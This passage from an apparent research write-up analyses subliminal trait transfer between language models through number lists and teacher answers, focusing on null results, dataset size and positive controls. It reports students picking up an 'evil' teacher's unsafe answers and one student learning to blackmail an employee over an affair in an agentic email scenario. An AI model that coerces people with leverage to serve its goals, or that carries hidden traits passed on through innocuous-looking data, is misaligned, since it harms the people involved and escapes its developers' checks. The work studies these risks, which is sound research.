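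The amount of data needed also depends on the training method. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the number lists itself and learns from the teacher's token probabilities for them. With 10,000 examples, the average trait score for animals was −0.15, which looks like a null result, but with 80,000 it was +2.15. For ordinary training at LoRA rank 32, the score rose from 0.41 to 3.18 over the same range, still far below the 10.03 that rank 8 reached. This agrees with the reply's finding that higher ranks need more data.

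Transfer of a more worrying trait also grew with the amount of data. One teacher had a system prompt telling it to be evil, and its students were again trained only on numbers. Judge models rated 2.0% of a control student's answers to open questions as unsafe. With the evil teacher's data, the figure was 10.7% at 10,000 examples, 23.0% at 20,000 and 33.7% at 40,000. Five people who rated the answers without knowing which student wrote them gave similar figures, rising to 38.0%. Yet the probability that these students would begin to refuse a harmful request hardly changed, so testing only refusals would have given a negative result at every dataset size.

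A null result at one dataset size cannot prove that a larger dataset would also fail to transfer the trait. A researcher can, however, repeat the experiment at several sizes and report the range tested, as in "no effect above 2 points with up to 100,000 examples". Finding no effect across a hundredfold increase in size is much stronger evidence than a single null result at 10,000 examples. For a developer, the size that matters is the one planned for the real training run, because a small pilot may miss a trait that the full dataset would transfer.

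### Blackmail in three students

Nemotron picked up blackmail from Gemma 4, but two other students in the experiment did not. In each case, the model works through a company's emails, finds that its goals conflict with the company's plans, and learns of an employee's affair that it could use as leverage.

A weak teacher does not explain the null results in Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama 3.2 3B. The teacher, Gemma, blackmailed nearly every time, and the rise in Nemotron, a 120-billion-parameter chat model from Nvidia, shows that Gemma's ordinary answers can pass the habit on. Nemotron went from blackmailing in 7 of 150 trials (4.7%) to 116 of 450 (25.8%). After training on Gemma's answers, Qwen blackmailed in 0% to 1% of trials, with 90 trials per condition, and Llama did so in 1 of 30 trials, or about 3%.

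With at most one case in 90, the Qwen student's true rate is unlikely to exceed about 5%, far below Nemotron's, so the number of trials is not the main problem here either. The same base model had also picked up negative emotion from Gemma 3, with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data, so it can learn from another model's answers. This is only a partial positive control, because the trait and the teacher were different and the student answered without reasoning first.

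The transcripts don't support a lack of ability very well as an explanation for the negative result. Both students engaged with the scenario, and both used the email tool inconsistently. Ability was still a reasonable thing to suspect, because the blackmail scenario requires the model to reason through a long set of emails and then send one with a software tool. Nemotron had already had chat training, while the Qwen student was a much smaller base model.

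They did seem to differ in what they made of the affair. In one transcript, the Qwen student marked the emails about it "Personal - Ignore" and sent a single message about the strategic consequences of the company's plans. In a transcript where the Nemotron student also refrained from blackmail, it first considered using the affair as leverage and worried about whether that was ethical. The rate of blackmail is a product of two quantities:

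P(blackmail) = P(sees the leverage) × P(blackmails, having seen it).

If the Qwen student rarely notices the leverage, a low overall blackmail rate is weak evidence of what it would do when it does notice. Two transcripts are too few to tell how often it notices, but someone could label the rest for this without training a new model. Google DeepMind measured both noticing and blackmail in its own blackmail experiment.

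A floor effect could also account for the Qwen result. Nemotron's odds of blackmail rose about sevenfold. If Qwen's rate started at 0.1%, the same rise would take it to 0.7%, and 90 trials would most likely contain no cases. A version of the scenario in which the untrained Qwen model blackmails more often would test this.

The null result for Llama is much weaker evidence. About half of the trained student's answers became incoherent (see the section on measurement), and the one flagged answer proposed using the affair but broke off before sending anything. One case in 30 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 15%. If only 16 of the 30 answers were coherent, the upper limit among those is about 26%, which is Nemotron's rate. The experimenter attributes the result to the model's small size and the unfamiliar task, and in this case lack of ability is the best explanation.

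### A positive control that failed

The same experimenter wanted to study confusion about the date and first looked for a teacher that had it. Eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models each summarised 64 documents dated 2026. These models tend to treat 2023 or 2024 as the current year, so the documents were dated in their future. A judge model checked their reasoning and summaries for any doubt that the date was real, and flagged none.

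Without the positive controls, the eight models' zeros would look like good evidence that they lack the trait. The controls were three newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, in which Google DeepMind had studied the confusion, and they also scored 0 of 64. The screen may therefore be unable to detect the trait in any model, so the eight models' zeros are almost no evidence of how they would behave in a test that can detect it.

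Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a score of 0 in 64 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.6% on this task. Pooling the three controls gives 0 in 192 and an upper limit of about 1.5% for their average rate, but all three used the same 64 prompts, so the extra trials add less information than their number suggests. If summaries rarely lead a model to bring up the date, running more models on them won't make a negative result more informative.

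The experimenter sensibly dropped the trait without training a student, because a teacher that shows a trait in fewer than 5% of answers would pass on very little that anyone could measure. But it would have been a mistake to report that Gemma models are free of date confusion.

A second positive control, a model told in its system prompt to doubt the date, could show which part of the screen failed. It should produce obvious examples, so if the judge misses them, the judge is at fault. If the judge catches them, the summarising task is more likely the problem, and the next step is to give Gemini 3 Flash the test in which Google DeepMind found the confusion. A zero for Gemma would be informative only once Gemini 3 Flash scores well above zero.

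### Models that seem immune

van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in Ministral-8B, whether the trait was an animal, an actor or a politician and whether the carrier was numbers or chess moves. They suggest that the vulnerability may be avoidable and that it is worth finding out what makes Ministral different. Possible causes, in their view, include its safety training, its chat template and the way it responds to fine-tuning.

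The null result is unlikely to come from a single unlucky run, because it covers many traits with five training seeds each, or from a broken student, because Ministral gave valid answers most of the time. Other explanations remain open. All three model families trained with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.0002, and the paper reports no search over learning rates for Ministral and no larger datasets. It also reports no check that the prompted Ministral teachers preferred their animals or that the preference altered the numbers they generated. Finally, it counts only sampled answers, which can hide a change in probability.

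Related experiments make it doubtful that Ministral-8B is generally immune to trait transfer. In Tang and Yen's experiment, a Ministral model of the same size became more or less careful about harm depending on its teacher, though it learned from ordinary reasoning, not numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that Mistral 7B, an earlier model from the same company, did respond to number lists. When the teacher favoured one colour, the student's probabilities shifted towards similar colours. Neither result shows that Ministral-8B would pick up an animal preference from numbers, but both make it worth trying a few learning rates and a larger dataset before looking for something in the model that blocks transfer.

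Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B seem to contradict each other. Nief and colleagues trained it on three-digit numbers from teachers that loved cats, eagles or wolves, and found almost no transfer in sampled answers at the LoRA ranks they tried. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* used two-digit numbers from teachers that each loved one of 30 cities, and measured log-probabilities. After subtracting the average for each student and each city, it found that cities from the same region as the teacher's favourite had gained 0.63 nats more than cities from other regions. None of 100,000 random regroupings of the cities produced a gap that large.

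That comparison shows that number lists can change Llama's preferences in a way that depends on the teacher's trait, which rules out the simplest explanation of the null result, that nothing passes from teacher to student. It doesn't show that a Tokyo-loving teacher made its student prefer Tokyo, because it leaves out the teacher's own city. It also comes from one seed, with no sampled answers.

Both results could be right. A gain of 0.63 nats would raise an answer's probability from 1% to about 1.9%, which variation between students could easily hide. The carriers may also matter, since shorter numbers transferred preferences more strongly in Qwen. The way Llama represents cities may also suit this kind of transfer better than the way it represents animals. Training differed too. The city study used α = 32 at rank 8, so by the rough calculation above, its add-on changed the model four times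 as fast as a rank-8 add-on in the animal study.

The easiest next step is to compare the probabilities that the Llama students trained on animal data assign to "cat", "eagle", "wolf" and related animals with those of a control student. If they are higher than the control's, sampling had hidden the transfer. If not, the researcher can train new students and change one thing at a time, starting with α, then the length of the numbers, then the trait.
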